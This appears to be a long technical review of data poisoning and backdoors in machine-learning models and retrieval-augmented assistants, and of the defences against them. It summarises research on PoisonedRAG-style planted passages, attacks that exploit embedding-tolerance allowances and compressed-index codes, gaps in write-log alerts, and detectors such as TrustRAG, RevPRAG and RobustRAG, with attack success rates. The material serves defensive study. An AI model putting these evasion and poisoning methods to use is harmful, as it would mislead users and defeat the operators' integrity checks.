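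In practice, the test made far fewer errors than the bound allows. The team ran it on held-out images, half of them with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, it missed slightly less poison and raised slightly fewer false alarms than the best earlier detector they compared it with. On photographs of traffic signs, it missed 1.2 percentage points more poison and raised 0.4 points fewer false alarms. Against a subtler attack that succeeded only 35% of the time, it missed 9.0% of the poison and falsely flagged 3.0% of the clean data. The team supplied images with the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to wait for such an image to turn up.

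### A spectral test of the model

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, look for poison in how a model's loss, the measure of its error, responds to small changes in the input. Where the loss is otherwise flat, a small change δ has roughly this effect:

```
change in loss ≈ ½ × (curvature along δ) × (length of δ)²
```

If a trigger of length 0.5 raises the loss by 4, the curvature in that direction must be about 32. The trigger barely changes a clean model's loss, so the clean model's curvature in that direction is close to zero. The test therefore looks for a direction with unusually high curvature, which appears as a spike in the spectrum of a matrix called the input Hessian.

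Earlier spectral tests examined the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Granziol and Flynn show why these tests can miss poisoning. In linear regression, the matrix describing this curvature depends only on the inputs, and a faint trigger on a small share of them hardly changes it. In a simple model that recognised handwritten digits, poisoning raised the largest curvature with respect to the weights only marginally, but substantially raised the largest curvature with respect to the inputs.

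The exact results are for linear regression on random data, with two labels and one fixed pattern added to the poisoned inputs. The paper reports that experiments on larger image networks and transformers (the type of network behind language models) agree with the theory. It describes its detection algorithms as preliminary, and they are meant to show whether a network is poisoned, so somebody would still have to find the examples responsible. The theory also assumes that the trigger is a small numerical change, which makes sense for pixels but is harder to define for words.

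### One attack against eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues designed an attack that leaves very little for a detector to find. It makes a model favour a chosen subject, using poisoned examples that look like short, ordinary answers to general questions. The team fine-tuned four models on 52,000 such examples, with Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom as the subject. They then asked each model 50 questions about its favourite things and counted how often its answers named the subject.

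None of the 11 defences, including a control that removed a random 10% of the data, reliably removed the poison. Even with a full description of the attack, the reviewing model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, no more than the share the ordinary reviewer flagged in clean data. The table gives the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini after some of the defences.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
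|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts against a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Review with full knowledge of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

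Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from even the strongest filters as marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, although the rate for the UK went up. The classifier was trained on labelled samples of the same poison it had to detect, an advantage no real defender would have. It stopped the attack for Stalin but failed for the other three subjects.

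The results for the 2018 methods call for more caution because the main datasets were entirely poisoned. These methods look for a minority of odd examples, so they had no clean majority to compare against. In the two-dimensional example, adding (3, 3) to every representation would also move the average by (3, 3) and leave every score unchanged. The researchers also used embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model, whereas the original methods examine the poisoned model's own activations. The methods might have performed better in a test that used those activations and a small share of poisoned examples.

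The team also made a version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The other defences, paraphrasing and review with full knowledge of the attack, still failed to stop it, however.

This attack depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a fixed number of documents. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Limiting the share of data from any one supplier, or adding many trusted examples, would probably weaken the attack.

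Testing the finished model was more informative than filtering, at least for models without a trigger. When the researchers questioned the models directly, a judging model flagged a problem in every evaluation of a poisoned model and in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Direct questioning did much worse on models with a trigger. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they didn't formally test human reviewers.

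### Behaviour that never appears in the data

A developer who searches the training data for a model's strange answer can find nothing even when poisoned data caused that answer. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. The models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data.

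The purpose was benign, since a publisher could plant such a secret in a dataset and later test whether someone's model had trained on it. A clean model would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of matching the secret responses as well as the largest model did. The models' scores on standard benchmarks didn't noticeably change, and further training on clean data didn't remove the secret. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the training data. When the researchers quadrupled the training data without adding poison, one measure of how well the model had learned the secret fell only from 25% to 20%.

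This poison was easy to find by other means because it read like scrambled text. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned passage as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would work too, but they give the poison's perplexity without a figure for clean text, so the claim is hard to judge. They also don't report how much clean data the classifier would discard. They didn't try to disguise the passages, and they leave open whether someone could make a version that reads naturally.

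Their result still shows that the common shortcut of filtering only for the harmful output, such as a dangerous tyre pressure or a malicious command, misses poisoned examples that don't contain that output.

### Is there any general way to recognise poison?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work in general unless it assumes something about the data or the attack. They make the argument about images, and it has four premises:

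1. A trigger is a feature, meaning a pattern in the input that the model has learned to connect with an answer. Cat ears are a feature in the same sense.
2. Clean datasets already contain features that work as triggers. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball".
3. An attacker can use a natural-looking feature. The researchers pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cats without changing any labels, and the trained model then tended to see a cat whenever they added a hat to another picture.
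4. Nobody has a formal description of what natural images look like, so there is no standard by which the hats are out of place and the tennis balls are not.

Without further assumptions, a detector therefore has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls. This rules out a universal detector, but a word count can still catch a nonsense trigger word because it relies on the assumption that poison contains unusual words.

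*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) independently supports the second premise. It reports finding patches that act like backdoors in image models trained on clean data, including models downloaded from the internet. But not every backdoor resembles a natural weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone might find the tennis ball by chance. A malicious trainer can plant these backdoors so that the model looks exactly like a clean one. Inspecting the training examples wouldn't address this danger, because it comes from an untrusted trainer.

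The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge in practice. A developer with a trusted clean dataset doesn't need a formal description of nature, since the dataset shows what normal examples look like. This is how Esfandiari and colleagues can prove anything at all, and their result is consistent with the argument because the clean dataset is itself an assumption. The same goes for other defences, which Khaddaj and colleagues sort by what they take for granted:

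| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the model's activations | The poisoned and clean examples overlap |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean inputs | The poisoned examples have correct labels and do help |
| Every important clean pattern has more examples than an attacker could plant | Some important patterns are rare |

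Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, such as its confidence in their labels, when k other examples with that feature are in the training data. The strength is the gain from adding one more:

```
strength at k = g(k + 1) - g(k)
```

A working backdoor has to raise g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large at some point in between. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would then have no reason to flag the attacker's first. That reply is reasonable if the goal is a robust model, but less satisfactory for an investigator who wants to know whether somebody attacked the company. Removing a strong natural feature could also mean deleting the only pictures of a rare dog breed.

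The method did well in the team's eight tests on CIFAR-10. After they deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in one test), accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 83% and 86% in every test, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help on clean data, did better in six tests but worse in the other two, where the poisoned pictures had correct labels.

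The assumption failed in one of the eight tests because there was so much poison that adding one more poisoned example made no difference, and the measured strength fell to almost zero. The researchers fixed this by measuring the strength on smaller samples of the data, but they could see the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned. The method also estimates each example's influence by training 100,000 small models per dataset, which is infeasible for a large language model.

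Provenance records offer another way to distinguish planted examples from natural patterns. If a manifest shows that 300 pictures of cats in hats came from one account on one afternoon, somebody may well have planted them. If they came from 300 unconnected photographers over ten years, the pattern probably arose naturally.

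## Watching a retrieval database for changes

A training set stops changing once training begins, but people and programs may edit a retrieval database every day. The bicycle shop's customer assistant, for example, looks up passages in repair guides that mechanics correct and suppliers replace. To catch poisoning, the shop has to tell approved edits from unapproved ones.

An edit is unauthorised if nobody with the right to approve it did so. Checks for changes can catch an intruder's edit even when it makes the passage correct, for example by changing a wrong pressure of 80 bar back to 8. They can't catch the original error if a mechanic with the right to approve the edit typed 80 by mistake. To find that error, somebody has to judge what the passage says.

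### From a repair guide to an index entry

Suppose the shop imports a supplier's repair guide. A program splits the guide into passages, and passage 12 gives the tyre pressures. An embedding model computes the passage's embedding, also called its vector. The database adds the vector to its index, a structure that lets it find the vectors nearest to a question's vector without checking every one. Many indexes store each vector as a compressed code.

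An attacker could alter any of these items, so each needs a record. (The details below are invented.)

| Item | Source | Content hash | Program and version | Writer and time | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | Supplier's website | 3f9a | Importer 4 | Import account, 9 June, 02:00 | Head mechanic |
| Passage 12 | 3f9a | c2d7 | Text splitter 2 | Import account, 02:01 | Same |
| Vector | c2d7 | 88e1 | Embedding model 1.5, batches of 32 | Import account, 02:03 | Same |
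| Index entry | 88e1 | 05bb | Index builder 7 | Database, 02:04 | Same |

The version matters most for the vector, because two embedding models turn the same text into unrelated numbers. Without the version, the shop could mistake a model upgrade for tampering.

Some edits should require stricter approval than others. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a system in which adding a passage requires only one key, but replacing or deleting one requires signatures from several editors. Together with hashes and a version log, these rules stopped all 12 test updates designed to break them.

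Operators mostly have to build such records themselves. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and FAISS, and found no built-in way to check that a stored vector is unchanged. Wanger also maintains VectorPin, a free tool that fills this gap, and so has an interest in that finding. VectorPin attaches a signed record to each vector, containing a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the embedding model's name and the time. When a check fails, VectorPin reports whether the cause is an altered vector, altered text, a different model or a bad signature.

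A valid record doesn't show that the vector was right when the tool signed it. Somebody could also copy a passage, its vector and its record over another entry. The signature would still be valid unless the record identifies the entry it belongs to, which is optional in VectorPin. If somebody deletes a passage along with its record, the check won't detect the deletion, so the shop also needs a manifest of everything the database should contain.

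### Comparing the text with the manifest

The simplest check is to compare the hash of every stored passage with the one in the manifest, as with a dataset's files. This reveals any change to the stored text since the last approval, as long as accounts that can write to the database can't also rewrite the manifest.

This check misses an edit that changes only a passage's vector. An attacker could leave all the text unchanged, including the tyre pressures, and alter the vector of a passage about refunds so that the database returns that passage when a customer asks about tyre pressure. Adding a hash of each vector to the manifest would expose the edit, but only if the vector was right when somebody computed the hash. A supplier who sends passages with ready-made vectors could have altered the vectors before signing the package.

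### Re-embedding the text

The shop can check a supplier's vectors by running the text through the same embedding model and comparing the new vectors with the stored ones. They can differ slightly without tampering because of rounding, as in repeated training runs, or because of batch size. In one low-precision set-up that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested, repeating the job with the same settings gave identical vectors, but changing the batch size from 32 to 64 shifted some numbers by up to 0.03.

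The shop therefore has to accept small differences, measured as the angle between the two vectors, and an attacker can exploit that allowance. Suppose a customer's question lies 30° from the right passage and 35° from the closest wrong one. If the check accepts differences of up to 6°, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector 6° towards the question. It is then 29° away and comes first. In general, the attack works if:

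```
angle to closest wrong passage - angle to right passage < accepted difference
```

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these gaps with two embedding models, each on more than 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading test. They included only questions for which the right passage normally ranked first.

| Accepted difference | Questions exposed, BGE-M3 | Questions exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
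| 0.04° (rounding between two types of processor) | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 25.31° (low-precision arithmetic, measured for MiniLM) | 100% | 98.4% |

These are the questions that an attacker who knew their exact wording could target one at a time, so a single tampered database wouldn't cause wrong answers to all of them. On a small computer running a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted a note stating that the requested information was unavailable. Correct answers still fell from 75% to 39% with the 25.31° allowance, but barely changed with the 2.56° allowance.

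Compressed indexes make the problem worse because compression alone can move a vector by tens of degrees. In a FAISS index of 57,638 documents, the researchers altered the compressed code of one document for each of 60 questions. All 60 altered codes passed the angle check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the questions.

They fix this by comparing the codes themselves. The checker re-embeds the text, compresses the result in the same way and requires the codes to match, except where a rounding difference could have moved a value to the neighbouring one. It then overwrites the stored code with its own. This method caught all 60 alterations and accepted every untampered vector in the samples, but operators would have to measure the rounding differences on their own machines.

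If an attacker rewrites the text and computes a new vector to match, re-embedding does not detect the edit, but the comparison with the manifest would.

### Reading the write log

A write log lists each addition, edit and deletion, with the account and the time. The shop can set alerts for an account that has never written before, an unusual number of deletions, or a data source redirected to a new location. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, also suggests watching for changes outside office hours.

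A sudden increase in the number of entries is the easiest sign to spot. According to DZone, a site for software developers, the security company Snyk planted 274,944 entries in a vector store in an August 2025 demonstration, all carrying the same instruction. An alert on the number of writes should catch that, but it wouldn't catch a change to a single entry, such as an altered tyre pressure.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* is a ready-made alert for Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. Every five minutes, it searches Amazon's activity log for eight kinds of successful action:

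- adding documents directly, or deleting them
- starting an import from a data source
- creating, changing or deleting a data source
- changing or deleting a whole knowledge base

The rule raises an alert only the first time an account does any of these things within a set period. This keeps routine imports from flooding reviewers with alerts, but if someone steals an account that already imports documents every night, the rule won't raise an alert, even if the thief deletes half the database. New staff and new automated jobs will trigger it, so Elastic advises checking alerts against planned changes.

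Two of the eight actions, adding and deleting documents directly, don't appear in Amazon's log unless the customer switches on extra logging. Elastic calls these direct changes the primary route for poisoning, but a customer who installs the rule and keeps the default settings would miss them. The rule also covers only Bedrock's own events. If an intruder edits a repair guide in the storage folder that feeds the database, the rule can detect only the next import, which probably runs under a familiar account. It would also miss the change if someone bypassed Bedrock and edited a vector in the underlying store.

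### Asking the same questions every day

The shop can also run a fixed list of questions against the database each night, record which passages come back and in what order, and compare the results with the previous night's. If the refunds passage suddenly comes first for a question about tyre pressure, somebody should look into it. This check can reveal a change to the text, the vector or the index, even if the log didn't record it. The comparison should include the passages' hashes, since an edit from 8 bar to 80 may leave the ranking unchanged.

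The obvious weakness is coverage. A thousand questions that each return five passages can show at most 5,000 passages, or 0.5% of a database of a million. Even a question on the right subject may miss the edit if its wording differs from the question the attacker targeted. With the 25.31° allowance in the MiniLM tests, an attacker who knew a question's exact wording succeeded on 98.4% of questions, but one who knew only other questions about the same passage succeeded on 44.0%. A test question could likewise be unaffected while real customers got the wrong passage. Legitimate additions will also change the results, so the shop has to compare each difference with the approved edits.

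### One silent edit among a million passages

Suppose an intruder changes one passage in a database of a million, and the shop checks a fresh random sample of 1% each day. Each sample has a 1% chance of including the altered passage, so the wait is 1 / 0.01 = 100 days on average. It could easily be longer:

```
chance of still missing the edit after n days = 0.99^n
```

After 100 days, this chance is about 37%. The shop would need 299 daily samples to have a 95% chance of finding the edit.

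| When the shop checks | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh random 1% each day | 100 days | No limit |
| A different 1% each day until it has checked everything | About 50 days | 100 days |
| Every passage each night | About half a day | One day |
| Each passage when the log records a write to it | Almost none | No limit if the log missed the write |

Checking the database's passages in turn is faster than drawing fresh samples, but the shop should keep the order secret. An intruder who knew the order could restore the original passage just before it was checked.

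A computer can hash a million short passages in minutes at most, so there is little reason to check only a sample of the hashes. Wanger recommends checking every vector against its signed record each night or each hour. Sampling is more useful for re-embedding, which is much slower. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis timed re-embedding on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. At those speeds, a million passages would take about 12 hours with MiniLM and 21 days with the larger BGE-M3. A server would be much faster, but the time would still depend on the embedding model.

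A sensible arrangement is to check each passage as soon as the log records a write to it and to compare all the hashes every night, in case a change was not logged. How well this would work against real intruders is unknown. Elastic gives no detection rate for its rule, and there seem to be no field data on how often any of these checks catches tampering.

### How outside content got into Ask Astro

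An attacker may not need access to the database if its import program collects text from the public. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes this problem in a chatbot that answered questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. Ask Astro imported Stack Overflow discussions and comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, as well as official manuals.

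Ask Astro's most serious flaw was that it had no process for removing a document after its source disappeared. Someone could post a false discussion just before an import and delete it just afterwards. The forum's moderators might never see it, but the chatbot would keep using it. Carlini and colleagues had described the same timing problem with Wikipedia's snapshots.

Two bugs in the import program allowed a second kind of poisoning. One let a later commenter hide the earlier part of a discussion. The other let a comment look like a separate discussion with invented authors, so a false answer could seem to come from the software's makers. The developers fixed this flaw after the audit. Trail of Bits found these weaknesses by examining the system and did not report that anyone had exploited them.

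None of the four change checks would have raised a clear alarm. The stored text would have matched a manifest made during the import, the vectors would have matched the text, and the log would have shown the usual import account. If the importer had stored the author's account name from GitHub's own data, a reviewer could have seen that it didn't match the name in the text. Regularly checking the original pages would have revealed that the discussions had been deleted.

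Trail of Bits recommends deleting a passage promptly when its source disappears, but warns against relying on this alone. A forum's moderators may not share the chatbot operator's aims, and they may leave a false answer up for years. The company therefore wants people to review the database itself and log their decisions in its provenance records.

### Verifiable vector databases

A company that hosts the shop's database could leave every passage intact and still return the wrong ones. It might search only part of the database to save money, or use last month's copy. Verifiable vector databases let a customer check that the results came from running the agreed search on a particular version of the database.

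In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the host publishes a Merkle-tree commitment to each version of the database. If a customer disputes an answer, the host produces a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed search on that version returns the passages used for the answer. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VIDA, which instead gives the customer enough signed information to repeat the search path, with short proofs and compressed codes in place of the vectors. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a third system.

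| System | Vectors searched | Numbers per vector | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDA | 999,000 | 3,072 | 0.5 seconds for the search, transfer and check |
| V3DB | 1 million | 128 | 6 to 29 seconds per proof |
| V3DB | 1 million | 960 | 12 to 264 seconds per proof |
| VERIF | 32 million | 128 | 5.9 seconds per proof |
| VERIF | 8 million | 768 | 11.6 seconds per proof |

The times aren't directly comparable because the systems use different indexes and hardware. V3DB ran on a server with 256 hardware cores, and its range of proof times depends on how the operator divides up the index. VIDA is fast enough to check every answer in many applications. An earlier method took 1.5 seconds with the same compression, but VIDA's index took more than five times as long to build. V3DB produces proofs only on request because, at six seconds each, proving 10,000 answers a day one after another would take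 nearly 17 hours.

These proofs make it harder for a host to edit passages unnoticed. An edited passage can't appear in a proven answer until the host commits to a new version, and the shop can refuse any version it hasn't approved. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the data's owner is honest, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof will still pass if the host committed to a manipulated version.

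### A source page that changes after approval

Suppose the supplier's website gives the right tyre pressure when the shop first imports the guide, but somebody later changes the page to say 80 bar. That night, the importer fetches the page again, replaces passage 12, computes a new vector and updates the manifest. All the hashes match, re-embedding the passage gives the stored vector, and the log shows an ordinary import. A test question might reveal the new text, but only if the list includes one about that tyre.

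The shop can catch the change if the importer isn't allowed to update the approved manifest by itself. The importer should compare the page's new hash with the old one and hold any changed page until someone has reviewed the differences, which needn't slow down the rest of the import. *RAGdb*, a design for small devices, uses hashes to find the documents that have changed and reprocess only those, which makes re-indexing about ten times faster. The same list could go to a reviewer.

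Most changes will be new prices, dates and layouts. Comparing only the extracted text would filter out some of these. The shop could also accept price changes automatically and hold any change to a pressure or a safety warning. Automatic review of the rest is risky. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested whether a language model that flags contradictions could catch updates that quietly changed one fact. It scored 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because it tended to classify a near-copy as agreeing with the original.

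### An agent that writes its own memory

Some agents save notes from their conversations and retrieve them later, so their memory is a retrieval database that they edit themselves. OWASP applies the same integrity controls to the plans an agent stores while running and to other retrieval data. It makes sense to treat memories the same way.

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that a certain tyre now takes 80 bar, and the assistant saves this as a fact. The edit is authorised because the assistant has permission to write. There is no earlier version to compare it with, and the vector matches the text. In the log, the edit is one more write from an account that makes thousands a day, and an alert like Elastic's would have fired only for the account's first write. Fixed test questions are little help because the answers change as the memory grows. The four checks would still catch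 an intruder who altered the note afterwards, but they can't show that the assistant should never have saved it.

The record is more useful if it lists the assistant only as the writer and the customer's conversation, web page or tool output as the source. If the shop finds one bad note, it can look up every other note from the same source. Agents may also combine old notes into summaries, so each summary needs a link to the notes it was made from. Otherwise the shop could delete the original note and leave the 80 bar figure in a summary.

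Nobody can approve every note by hand, but the shop can limit where the assistant uses them. It could keep each customer's notes in a separate store, so a false one would affect only that customer, and require a mechanic's approval before the assistant uses a note to answer anyone else.

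## Recognising poisoned passages in a retrieval database

A mechanic with permission to edit the bicycle shop's database could add a passage saying that a certain tyre takes 80 bar. The write log would show an ordinary edit and every hash would match, so the shop would have to recognise the poison from the passage itself or from its effect on the assistant's answers.

A poisoned passage works only if the database returns it when a customer asks the attacker's target question and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants.

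A poisoned passage has to come up in the search and change the answer, and each requirement can leave a trace. The search selects passages whose embeddings are close to the question's, so a poisoned passage may resemble the question more closely than legitimate passages do. If the attacker plants several passages for one question, they may also resemble each other. To change the answer, the passage usually has to contradict the other passages or what the model learned in training, and this conflict may be visible in the text or in the model's activations. Neither trace proves bad intent, because a legitimate FAQ page repeats its question word for word, and a typing error can make a legitimate guide contradict all the others.

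### Five passages among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues derived these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) and measured how easily an attacker could meet them. They used three standard question sets, each with its own database: Natural Questions (2,681,468 passages), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS MARCO (8,841,823). From each set they took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five false passages per question to the database. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

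The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Across eight models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%, although the attacker could not see the database or query the retriever or the model. The attack was no less successful against a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The false passages in these tests combined a false claim with a copy of the target question, which helped them come up in the search. Both parts mattered. On Natural Questions, passages with only the copied question came up every time but produced the wrong answer for 3% of questions. Passages with only the false claim made up about half of the search results and produced the wrong answer for 69% of questions.

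When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, only 0.3% brought up a false passage and none of the answers changed. Nightly test questions would therefore probably miss this poison.

Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Flagging passages with high perplexity | Catching most of the poison meant flagging a large share of clean passages too |
| Deleting exact duplicates | No change in attack success |
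| Rewording the question before the search | Success fell from 97% to 87%, 99% to 93% and 91% to 79% on the three sets |
| Fetching 50 passages instead of five | Success was still 41% on HotpotQA |

Perplexity did not reliably reveal the false claims because a language model had written them in fluent English. The duplicate filter failed because that model had worded each passage differently. Retrieving 50 passages helped because poisoned text then made up only about a tenth of what the model answering the question read. However, this requires much more computation, and an attacker can respond by planting more passages.

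### When one passage is enough

The attacker seldom needs all five fetched passages to be false. Zou and colleagues found that the attack worked on 48% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset when only one of the five was false, and on 84% when three were. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to a single passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

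Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked how much planted passages depend on each other by giving them to the model one at a time. Five planted passages had produced the attacker's answer on 92 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and one passage alone was enough on 91 of them.

Some detectors can fail when there are several false passages. Dahal and Xiong tested two that look for an unusual gap or spread in how closely the fetched passages match the question, both set to a false positive rate of 1%. With one false passage per question on HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's claim. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such answers, presumably because all five passages matched the question about equally well. On Natural Questions, the detectors caught only 32 and 36 of 64 such answers even with one false passage.

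### Grouping similar passages

TrustRAG, the system that Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, describe, has the opposite weakness, because its first stage looks for several false passages that resemble each other. It works like this:

1. Sort the fetched passages into two groups by their embeddings.
2. Remove a group if its members are unusually alike in both meaning and wording.
3. Ask the model what it already knows about the question, and discard passages that conflict with the most consistent account or read like instructions.
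4. Let the model answer from its own knowledge or the remaining passages, whichever seems more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues scored the first two steps with F1, which combines the share of poison a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On Natural Questions, F1 was between 85 and 98 out of 100 when the attacker had planted two to five passages, but only 3 when there was one. They deliberately left lone false passages to the later steps, because a lone passage has no group to belong to. In databases without any poison, the grouping still removed 15% of the passages fetched for Natural Questions, 18% for HotpotQA and 29% for MS MARCO.

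The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions. It includes RobustRAG, a system that answers from each passage separately.

| False passages planted | Plain RAG | TrustRAG, grouping only | Full TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% attack success | 50% | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 46% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |
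| None (share of correct answers) | 71% | 65% | 82% | 61% |

The full system's good result against a single passage probably depends heavily on the choice of questions. This Llama model could answer 70% of the Natural Questions correctly without any passages, so its own knowledge often contradicted a false one. On HotpotQA it could answer only 38% without passages, and a single false passage succeeded 18% of the time, twice as often as on Natural Questions. The bicycle shop's model would have no knowledge of a tyre that went on sale last month, so it would lack this protection against a false passage about it.

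Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG and found that its measured benefit depends on what counts as a successful attack. On HotpotQA with one false passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses, both with and without the defence. But many of the defended responses mentioned the false claim only to question it. When a judging model counted only responses that endorsed the claim, it found 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

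A much simpler defence, instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, backfired by raising the number of endorsements from 35 to 61. It's also unclear whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of ordinary answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions without poison, the judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's responses as correct or incorrect.

### Reading the model's activations

A detector can also examine the model's activations instead of the passages themselves. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the activations in every layer at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. It does this for many questions with accurate passages and many with poisoned ones, then trains a small neural network to place the two kinds of recording far apart. When a customer asks a new question, the detector compares the new recording with the labelled ones and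 copies the label of the closest.

In tests on five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, RevPRAG caught 98.2% to 99.4% of poisoned answers on Natural Questions, with false positive rates of 0.6% to 1.9%. On HotpotQA it caught 97.0% to 98.5%. The detector reuses activations the model already computes, so it should add much less time than methods that call the model repeatedly.

RevPRAG's detection rates were more consistent than those of the two detectors that examine matching scores, but RevPRAG was trained on poisoned answers and tested on answers from the same collection. To prepare for a new kind of attack, the operator has to create examples of it and retrain RevPRAG. Tan and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know which model will answer, so the rates don't show how well RevPRAG would detect passages designed to evade it.

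RevPRAG learns only two labels, correct and poisoned, and an answer based on an honest typing error fits neither. The shop would want to know about that error too, but a flag wouldn't show whether the cause was a typing error or poisoning, or which of the five passages was responsible. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models over the internet don't normally provide.

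If the shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't try to identify poisoned passages. It splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. Correct answers can differ in wording ("Everest", "Mount Everest"), so one version of the system counts keywords instead of whole answers.

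Suppose a customer asks for a tyre's maximum pressure, which is 8 bar. The shop's database returns five passages, and the system treats each as its own group:

| Passages | Separate answers | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest, one poisoned | 8, 8, 8, 8, 80 | 8, by four to one |
| Two honest, three poisoned | 8, 8, 80, 80, 80 | 80, by three to two |
| Four honest but only one useful, one poisoned | 8, none, none, none, 80 | A tie |

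In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, and one persuasive falsehood can outweigh four uncorrupted passages. RobustRAG instead gets a separate answer from each passage, so one poisoned passage can change only one of the five answers, however the attacker words it. If the correct answer has a large enough lead, this limit lets the system prove that a given small number of corrupted passages would not overturn it, even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works.

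The guarantee doesn't help when the lead is too small. It also doesn't cover the three-passage attack in the table, because RobustRAG assumes that honest passages outnumber malicious ones, as *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out.

The tie in the last row may be common. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved passages don't directly contain the right answer. At that rate, only about 1.2 of every four honest passages would contain it on average. This may explain why a single false passage still defeated RobustRAG 27% of the time in their tests.

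Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two passages. Without any poisoned passages, RobustRAG answered 61% of questions correctly on Natural Questions with the Llama model, compared with 71% for plain RAG. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it answered 45% correctly, compared with 76% for plain RAG. RobustRAG took nearly 12 times as long as plain RAG on the same questions because it called the model 11 times for each one. TrustRAG took about twice as long as plain RAG.

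### Detectors that recognise the test

A detector's good score may depend on oddities in the poison used to test it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, they could confirm that the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word, as in PoisonedRAG. Five others used poison with an unusual length or repeated text. A detector could do well on these tests by picking up the copied question or the length, without identifying any false content.

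When only the copied question was deleted from PoisonedRAG's passages, the database still returned 93% of them for their target questions. RAGuard, a filter that looks for odd wording and an unusual match with the question, missed 19.1% of the original passages and 76.3% of the edited ones.

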